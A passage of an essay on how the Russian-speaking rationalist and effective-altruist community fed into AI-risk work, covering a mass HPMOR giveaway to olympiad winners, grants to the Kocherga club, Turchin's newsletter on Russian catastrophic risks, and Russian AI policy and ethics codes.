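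HPMOR is at less risk of a ban than *Pioneer Summer* because it contains little romance of any kind and no shop sells it. A ban would mostly affect the library copies and anyone still posting books to students. It would be hard to enforce against the thousands of sets in private homes, and the text is free to download. The audit may be the greater danger, since a Moscow court declared Navalny's foundation extremist in 2021. Even so, Samin's team was giving out copies when it last reported on them.

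### From a novel to work on AI risk

Samin wanted the books to do more than entertain. He expected their effect to work roughly like this:

1. A very able student reads the novel and passes it on to friends.
2. The student takes from it a habit of scientific thinking and a wish to do something about the world's problems.
3. Emails about 80,000 Hours and similar material introduce the student to effective altruism.
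4. The student joins the movement and chooses a cause, in some cases AI risk.

There is fairly good evidence that recipients wanted to read the book. Every student who got one had asked for it, and according to *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, more than half of those who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. But people who like a book are more likely to return a questionnaire about it. Some of the students had also read the novel online before they asked for a copy, so the printed set can't have changed much for them.

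The argument that the novel changes how people think rests mostly on its content. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, argued this at length when recommending a different project, Mikhail Yagudin's. He said that readers see characters form a hypothesis, make a prediction and give up the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The plot also follows rules, so an attentive reader can work out the ending in advance. He added that many leading people in his community, including some who made the fund's grants, had come to it through the novel. Because of this, they know a lot about its effects but are not neutral judges of it.

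Samin puts less weight on the science. He thinks the novel makes mathematically gifted readers act on a wish to save the world, and that the ideas about AI they pick up matter much less.

In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through HPMOR. But most of the people who collected their sets from Kocherga had gone no further than the novel, so evidently not all readers find their own way from the book to the community.

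The evidence that Russian readers go on to work on AI risk is entirely anecdotal. Samin says that most Russian effective altruists joined after reading the novel and then the Sequences, and that nearly everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety came to it because of HPMOR. The second claim is too strong, since Turchin published his first books on extinction two years before Yudkowsky posted the first chapter, but it may be true of people who started later. Samin also mentions a gold medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics who was working through ARENA, a training course in AI safety. Another commenter, a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, said that reading the novel ten years earlier was partly why he went into the field.

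These stories have the same weakness as the ten centenarians in Thomas's example about diet, because they start with people who ended up in AI safety and work back to what those people had read. To estimate the effect of a free copy, a researcher would have to count how many of the students who received one later worked on AI risk, and compare them with similar students who never had the book. Samin's list of recipients would make the count possible.

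### Fifteen hundred people and nobody to write to them

The list had hardly been used, however. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) wrote on 23 January that he could email 1,500 students and former students, over 60 of them medallists at the international mathematics or informatics olympiads. He said he had no time to do anything with them and the other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy. The only follow-up so far had been one email telling some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for gifted teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

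Invented numbers show how much this omission could matter. Suppose that half of the 1,500 read the novel, that one reader in ten takes up its values, and that one in ten of those ends up working on AI risk:

1,500 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5

Delivering the sets at $5 each would cost $7,500, or about $1,000 for each of the seven or eight new researchers, not counting the printing, which backers had already paid for. That would be very cheap, even if half of those researchers would have entered the field anyway. But if readers seldom go further unless someone contacts them, the last fraction is close to zero, and so is the number of new researchers.

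Samin proposed that a Russian-speaking researcher pick out the most promising medallists, send them a short account of existential risk and offer them a call. He argued that for most such researchers this would be a somewhat better use of time than technical work on alignment. At an hour each, 60 medallists would take less than two working weeks. This was a very small task for a project that had printed 21,000 sets of books, but it was left undone. Samin was still looking for ideas about what to do with these readers in his later post about their ratings.

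He also had a more modest aim, which didn't require anyone to join a movement. Some of these students will become Russia's machine-learning researchers, and if they already know the arguments about AI risk, it may be easier to persuade them not to build something dangerous or help start an arms race. So he hoped to give hundreds of copies to students at Yandex's School of Data Analysis, a leading route into machine learning in Russia. Knowing the arguments only weakly restrains someone whose employer or government wants the system built, but a novel is much more likely to teach readers an argument than to make them change careers.

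### Objections on the forums

Some readers thought the books were a waste. One commenter assumed that most recipients had never opened the novel or had read it only for fun, and pointed out that it was free online and contained little explicit discussion of effective altruism. Samin answered that the students had asked for it, often after seeing a critic or scientist recommend it, and that he couldn't sell the sets and give the money to something better. This was a good reason to give away books that had already been printed, since each cost only the postage, but it doesn't show that printing 20,000 extra sets was wise.

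The other IMO medallist who commented disagreed. They doubted that olympiad winners were a particularly useful audience and saw no value in giving this novel to people who might work on alignment.

The harshest criticism was about motive. One reader said that picking out "high-value targets" to help the movement sounded like a cult tactic. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided they wanted to.

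Cults usually hide their purpose from newcomers and make it hard to leave. According to prog.world, however, the Russian announcement openly stated that the book popularises critical thinking and effective altruism, and that the team hoped talented readers would do more good because of it. Students could also take the books and ignore every later email. The criticism is stronger for recipients who are still at school, because a 16-year-old who asks for a fantasy novel may not expect its publisher to take an interest in their career. Habryka raised the same concern about Yagudin's plan, and wrote that anyone trying to change the course of a minor's life should respect the minor's autonomy and avoid social pressure.

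### Yagudin's separate proposal

The commenter who called the books a waste thought an effective altruist grant of $28,000 had paid for them. Samin answered that no money from the movement had paid for printing his edition. The $28,000 was for Yagudin's 2019 plan, which also involved HPMOR and young mathematicians.

Yagudin wanted to give the novel to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and at the 2020 IMO, which Saint Petersburg was to host. He had spoken agreements with the organisers of both, and planned to include a leaflet from the Center for Applied Rationality. The application describes the recipients as medallists, but Habryka later explained that the organisers would give a copy to all 650 or so contestants. The cost comes to about $43 per contestant, several times the cost per set of Samin's edition, though Yagudin's readers would have come from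 many countries.

Habryka called the team the weakest part of the case for the grant, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind the Russian printing. Samin, who led that printing, has since said that there was no such coordination and that he was surprised to learn of the grant in 2019.

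The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended funding the plan, but a private donor agreed to fund it before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, had decided. The fund therefore paid nothing. The donor presumably sent the money, but it is not known how much of it Yagudin spent. Samin thought Yagudin should have returned most of it because the 2020 IMO was cancelled. The organisers actually held the IMO online because of the pandemic, so the books still could not be handed to contestants there in person.

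## What the Russian community contributed to AI safety

In 2019 Oliver Habryka recommended that the Long-Term Future Fund give $50,000 to Kocherga, but he was somewhat concerned that he knew of no "major insights or unusually talented people" from the Russian community. He suspected that he had missed them because of the language barrier. A community can also contribute by building institutions that train or support researchers, and by influencing its own government.

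### Ideas

Turchin had by then published several papers in English-language journals, so the language barrier doesn't explain why Habryka had no major ideas from Turchin in mind. Habryka was writing about a club, so he may not have counted Turchin as part of its community. He may also have known the papers and not considered them major.

Turchin's clearest influence on later work in AI safety was indirect, through his comments on the table of AI dangers that Yampolskiy published and the AI Risk Repository adapted. In his 2018 paper on preventing catastrophes, Turchin also suggested a test that suits AI proposals. It judges each measure by its chance of success, the chance that people will carry it out in time, what else they could do with the same resources, and the new risks it creates. For example, if dangerous AI is ten years away, a treaty that takes 20 years to negotiate would come too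 late, however well it would work. The test is useful as a checklist, but people still have to guess the answers.

Kocherga mostly taught techniques that Californians had invented, but English-speaking readers admired how Matyukhin ran it. In the comments on *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, one reader called Kocherga perhaps one of the most impressive things to come out of the rationality movement and thought other local groups should imitate it. Another told Matyukhin that people at the Center for Applied Rationality were very interested in discussing his course with him. He hoped to open clubs in other Russian cities, but there is no sign that he or anyone else did so before Kocherga closed.

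### The effective altruism group of 2016

Members of the Moscow community held a few effective altruism meetups in 2016. The introductory talks soon went stale, so five or six people formed a core team to organise something more ambitious. The team broke up, and Matyukhin later explained why on LessWrong.

The members disagreed about what the group was for. Some believed AI safety was the only cause that mattered. They wanted to study mathematics and computer science, discuss problems in utilitarianism, and eventually move abroad to work at MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute) or somewhere similar. Others argued that people could do useful work without being hardcore rationalists, and that the group should focus on local causes or at least not discourage them. The team translated parts of the movement's handbook, despite arguments against translating even that.

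Effective altruists also encouraged earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Matyukhin said this wasn't very appealing in Russia because incomes were much lower than in the United States. For example, a hypothetical programmer who earns $25,000 a year in Moscow and gives away a tenth donates $2,500. If he moved to California and earned $150,000, the same share would be $15,000.

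Members who wanted to do research or donate therefore had good reasons to leave Russia. This is a serious problem for a local group, because the more its members follow its advice, the fewer stay to run it. Matyukhin himself attributed the failure to a lack of time, shared vision and organisational capacity.

The Moscow members tried several times to restart the group but failed. By 2018 the main promoter of effective altruism in Russia was Alexey Ivanov of Saint Petersburg, who maintained its online resources, organised introductory talks and held meetups about AI safety. Matyukhin thought the movement could be much more active with one enthusiastic person who had managerial skills and ten hours a week to spare. He wasn't sure whether his community had such a person, or how much difference funding to hire one would make.

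### The $50,000 grant

Matyukhin had already applied to two other effective altruist funders. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned down his application for a community-building grant in December 2018 and asked him to reapply. He didn't, because the next round had only $150,000 and Kocherga might have had to compete with a separate EA Russia team. The EA Meta Fund, which funded movement-building projects, wasn't interested either. He had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund wasn't relevant to a club like his until somebody on LessWrong suggested it.

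In his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, Matyukhin described a gap between groups that hold a monthly meetup and the few large communities that get much more done. He wanted Kocherga to become a working model for closing that gap. The money would help him hire two more people, improve the workshops and build a website where members could arrange private meetings. The part of the application that the fund published doesn't mention AI, only that stronger local groups would help effective altruism and, through it, humanity's long-term future.

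Habryka supported the grant because the Russian community was surprisingly large, had translated Yudkowsky's work and had raised the money to print his novel. He also cited Kocherga's events, which drew roughly 100 people a week, and its members, who seemed to value careful thinking. He worried that they might lose this if they came to see themselves more as effective altruists, which he thought had happened to some other local groups.

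He was wrong, however, to call Kocherga financially self-sustaining. He cited Matyukhin's 2018 appeal as evidence, but Matyukhin wrote it because the club was losing money.

Habryka hoped the grant might benefit AI safety in two ways. People in Russia, or at least Russian speakers, might be able to do AI policy work that nobody else could. Talented Russians might also join the English-speaking groups, where he expected the vast majority of intellectual progress to happen.

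The grant to Kocherga was reasonable for its cost. In the same round, the fund gave four people $30,000 each to research AI alignment. Kocherga's grant was smaller than two of those combined, so it would have been good value if it had led just one more able person to spend several years on alignment.

### Sempere's evaluation

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked how the fund's grants had turned out. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and deliberately did not spend long on any of them. He left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows:

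| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere rated Kocherga "as successful as expected", but warned that the grant was hard for a non-Russian to evaluate. He relied mainly on Matyukhin, who told him the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which Kocherga became financially independent. It was holding 8 to 12 online events a week. Matyukhin had felt somewhat burnt out, but had become more optimistic about the project's value to effective altruism.

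This is fair evidence that the club had survived and stayed busy, since Matyukhin had been frank about its problems before. It provides very little evidence about AI safety. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about the same as it had been three years earlier, so the grant period had produced almost no new evidence about that impact.

Sempere was more demanding in his only other published evaluation, of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant "more successful than expected", but added that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain. It is also uncertain whether registrations for Kocherga's events led to any of these results.

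Somebody could have reduced that doubt fairly easily by sending people who had taken the club's courses a short questionnaire about what they were doing now and whether the club had anything to do with it. Matyukhin also had attendance records from membership cards, but in 2018 he had not yet found time to analyse them.

### Where some of the people went

Samin is the clearest example of someone from this community who now works on AI risk. According to his personal website, he runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute and puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 70 to 85 per cent. He thinks governments must be able to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI until people know how to do it safely. This is a global solution in Turchin's sense, of the "no AI" kind that Turchin and his co-authors rejected in 2019.

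The institute makes educational materials and advertisements about the danger. In his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Samin reports that its early advertisements brought people to a website explaining the technical arguments for about 10 cents a click. Some of those visitors may have left after a few seconds. He also says he changed the minds of 34 people at an event for supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up AI development. Both results are his own claims, and neither shows whether the people he reached did anything about AI afterwards.

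Samin also earned money to give away, an approach the 2016 group had found unattractive. He founded AudD, a company that identifies recorded music for customers such as Warner Music Group, and has donated over $100,000. Because he sells software worldwide, his giving isn't limited by a Russian salary, but few members of a discussion group could start such a company.

Nickolai Leshchov went to work in AI safety much earlier. He was born in Leningrad, now Saint Petersburg, and discovered the English-language LessWrong in 2009. From 2012 to 2014 he worked at MIRI as executive assistant to its director, Luke Muehlhauser. This can't be credited to Kocherga, which opened in 2015, or to the Moscow meetups, which began two years after he discovered LessWrong. He has followed effective altruism on and off since then, but there is no public sign that he was working on AI safety in 2025 or 2026.

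Matyukhin is harder to place, because his comments on the end of Kocherga don't say what he did after he left Russia.

Three people are far too few to show how much the community contributed, and a search for such people will mostly find those with public profiles. It would miss a Russian speaker who does technical research at a company and never writes about how he got there. Still, Russians seem to have been able to enter the field without a Russian institution, provided they read English well enough to use LessWrong.

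### Emigration and money

Habryka's two hopes for the grant were that people would go on to work for English-speaking organisations and that they would do AI policy work inside Russia. For those who emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the first became easier but the second much harder.

Samin could hardly do that kind of work now. In Russia he was a political activist who organised protests, coordinated election observers and helped Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation. He won cases against the government in Russian courts and later one in the European Court of Human Rights. These skills are useful for persuading officials, and he now uses them abroad. He thinks the Russian authorities would probably imprison him if he returned.

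The restrictions on sending money abroad that had limited what Samin could do with his books also made it harder for those who stayed in Russia to support AI safety. Even a well-paid Moscow programmer who wants to earn to give has to find a charity inside Russia, and most AI safety organisations are elsewhere. The restrictions would have been much less of an obstacle for the members of the 2016 group who argued for local causes.

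The restrictions do not stop anyone from studying, reading or doing research online. But the community lost the organisation that could have helped people do these things together or followed up with Samin's olympiad winners.

### A newsletter about Russian dangers

Turchin started a newsletter in the summer of 2019 to tell Western readers about risks they might miss because the news was in Russian. He planned an issue every three months. He wrote it in English, since most of his Russian friends could read English and had probably seen the news already.

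In the first issue, Turchin said his sources needed correcting for bias, because some Russian outlets exaggerate to attract attention and the new cold war distorts reporting. That summer a fire killed crew members on the Losharik, a deep-water nuclear submarine, and a speaker at their funeral said they had prevented a "planetary catastrophe". Turchin considered whether this referred to Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that can supposedly carry a 100-megaton warhead. He thought this unlikely because the submarine was too small to carry one, and concluded that the phrase was probably rhetoric. Few English-speaking researchers were in a position to do this careful work.

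Other items had little to do with human extinction. Turchin reported a claim by President Putin that wind turbines shake so much that worms crawl out of the ground. Turchin also reported the death of Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who had classified possible alien civilisations by their energy use. The only reader to comment on the issue on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested leaving out both items.

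The autumn issue had a more original idea. In September 2019 a gas explosion started a fire at Vector, a virus research centre near Novosibirsk and one of two places in the world that keep live smallpox. Turchin reported that no viruses had escaped, but warned of a "multipandemic" if an accident at such a place released many diseases at once. He suggested storing dangerous germs in different places. They would be less likely to all escape together, but there would be more buildings from which one could escape. Whether this is safer depends on how much worse several simultaneous epidemics would be than one.

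The seventh issue, *Russian x-risks newsletter fall 2020* (2020), reported progress on several nuclear weapons. Turchin thought that Poseidon, the new Sarmat missile and Perimeter (a system for retaliating even if Russia's leaders are dead) were together starting to look like a doomsday weapon. But he also reported that someone had stolen money meant for Sarmat and that the missile was late. This complicates his argument that poor management makes Russia dangerous, because corruption and incompetence can delay weapons as well as cause accidents.

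The newsletter gradually became a more general digest of Russian news. *Russian x-risks newsletter winter 2019-2020* (2020) suggested that Putin's daughter, who was to head a new AI centre, might succeed him. In September 2021, avturchin admitted in *Russian x-risks newsletter summer 2021* that the quarter had brought few events related to existential risk, and wrote mainly about COVID, forest fires and air crashes.

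After Russia invaded Ukraine, Turchin argued in *Russian x-risk newsletter March 2022 update* (2022) that, with international cooperation almost at an end, the only thing Russia could still "sell" was the absence of global catastrophes. He listed four that it could cause deliberately: a nuclear war, a biological disaster and, by limiting exports, a famine and an oil shortage. Russia produced only about 10 per cent of the world's oil, but supplied about a quarter of the oil traded between countries.

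Turchin's list mixes dangers of very different sizes, as his earlier map of extinction risks did. He wrote that an oil shortage would not be the end of the world for rich countries, though it could leave poor ones short of food. He also admitted that there was no public information about Russian biological risks, so he based that entry on what Russia might be able to do.

In the same issue he wrote that export restrictions had reduced the risk of a Russian "unfriendly AGI", because Russia would get no new supercomputers. Russia was already well behind. In late 2020 Sber, the state-controlled bank formerly called Sberbank, presented a "Russian GPT-3" that Turchin said was an enlarged GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. It had 700 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the real GPT-3 had 175 billion. Chip restrictions make it harder to train a leading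 model in Russia, but they don't prevent anyone there from downloading one that a foreign company has published.

### Russian AI policy

Russian officials have discussed some of the same dangers as Turchin, but there is no sign that they got the ideas from him or from Kocherga. In 2019 Sberbank said that AI could be humanity's last invention, a phrase that goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The bank also invited Bostrom to its conference, so its head, German Gref, could hear these arguments from Bostrom without a Russian intermediary.

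The government was more interested in building powerful AI than in restraining it. In October 2019 Putin signed a national strategy calling for fundamental research towards "strong" AI, meaning AI with general abilities. At Sberbank's AI conference the following month, Turchin noticed some "ritual words" about ethics but nothing about alignment. In spring 2020 the government made Moscow a special area for testing AI, with easier access to personal data, according to *Russian x-risks newsletter spring 2020* (2020).

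At the same conference in December 2020, Gref asked Putin whether machines might one day rise up against people. Putin replied that people would control the machines, and compared AI to the internet and nuclear energy. He accepted that there were risks and said people should think about them in advance and stop them, but he did not say how. His answer assumes that people will remain in control, which Yudkowsky and Turchin doubted.

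The closest match to the community's ideas is in *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* ("Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence"), which Russian companies and other organisations can choose to sign. Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of recursive self-improvement", the process at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument. It recommends that developers and others involved with AI cooperate to identify ways of creating "strong" AI and to prevent the threats it may pose, and that the state control the use of such AI.

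The clause goes further than many codes of ethics, but it is weak. Signing is voluntary, the code covers only civilian AI, and the clause sets no limit on building a self-improving system. State control of how people use strong AI would also come too late if the system escaped during development. The wording could easily have come from English-language writing, and the code doesn't credit anyone for it.

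The commission that implements the code seems to have given the subject little attention since. *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (Neznamov, 2024) presents the 42 ethical questions the commission considers most pressing, on subjects such as self-driving cars, bias, job losses and whether an AI should apologise if it offends someone. None is about human extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI. The editors chose the questions partly from the opinions of developers and users, so the omission may mean that few developers or users had raised the subject. But the editor-in-chief works for Sberbank and the scientific editor for Yandex, and both companies build AI that stricter rules would affect.
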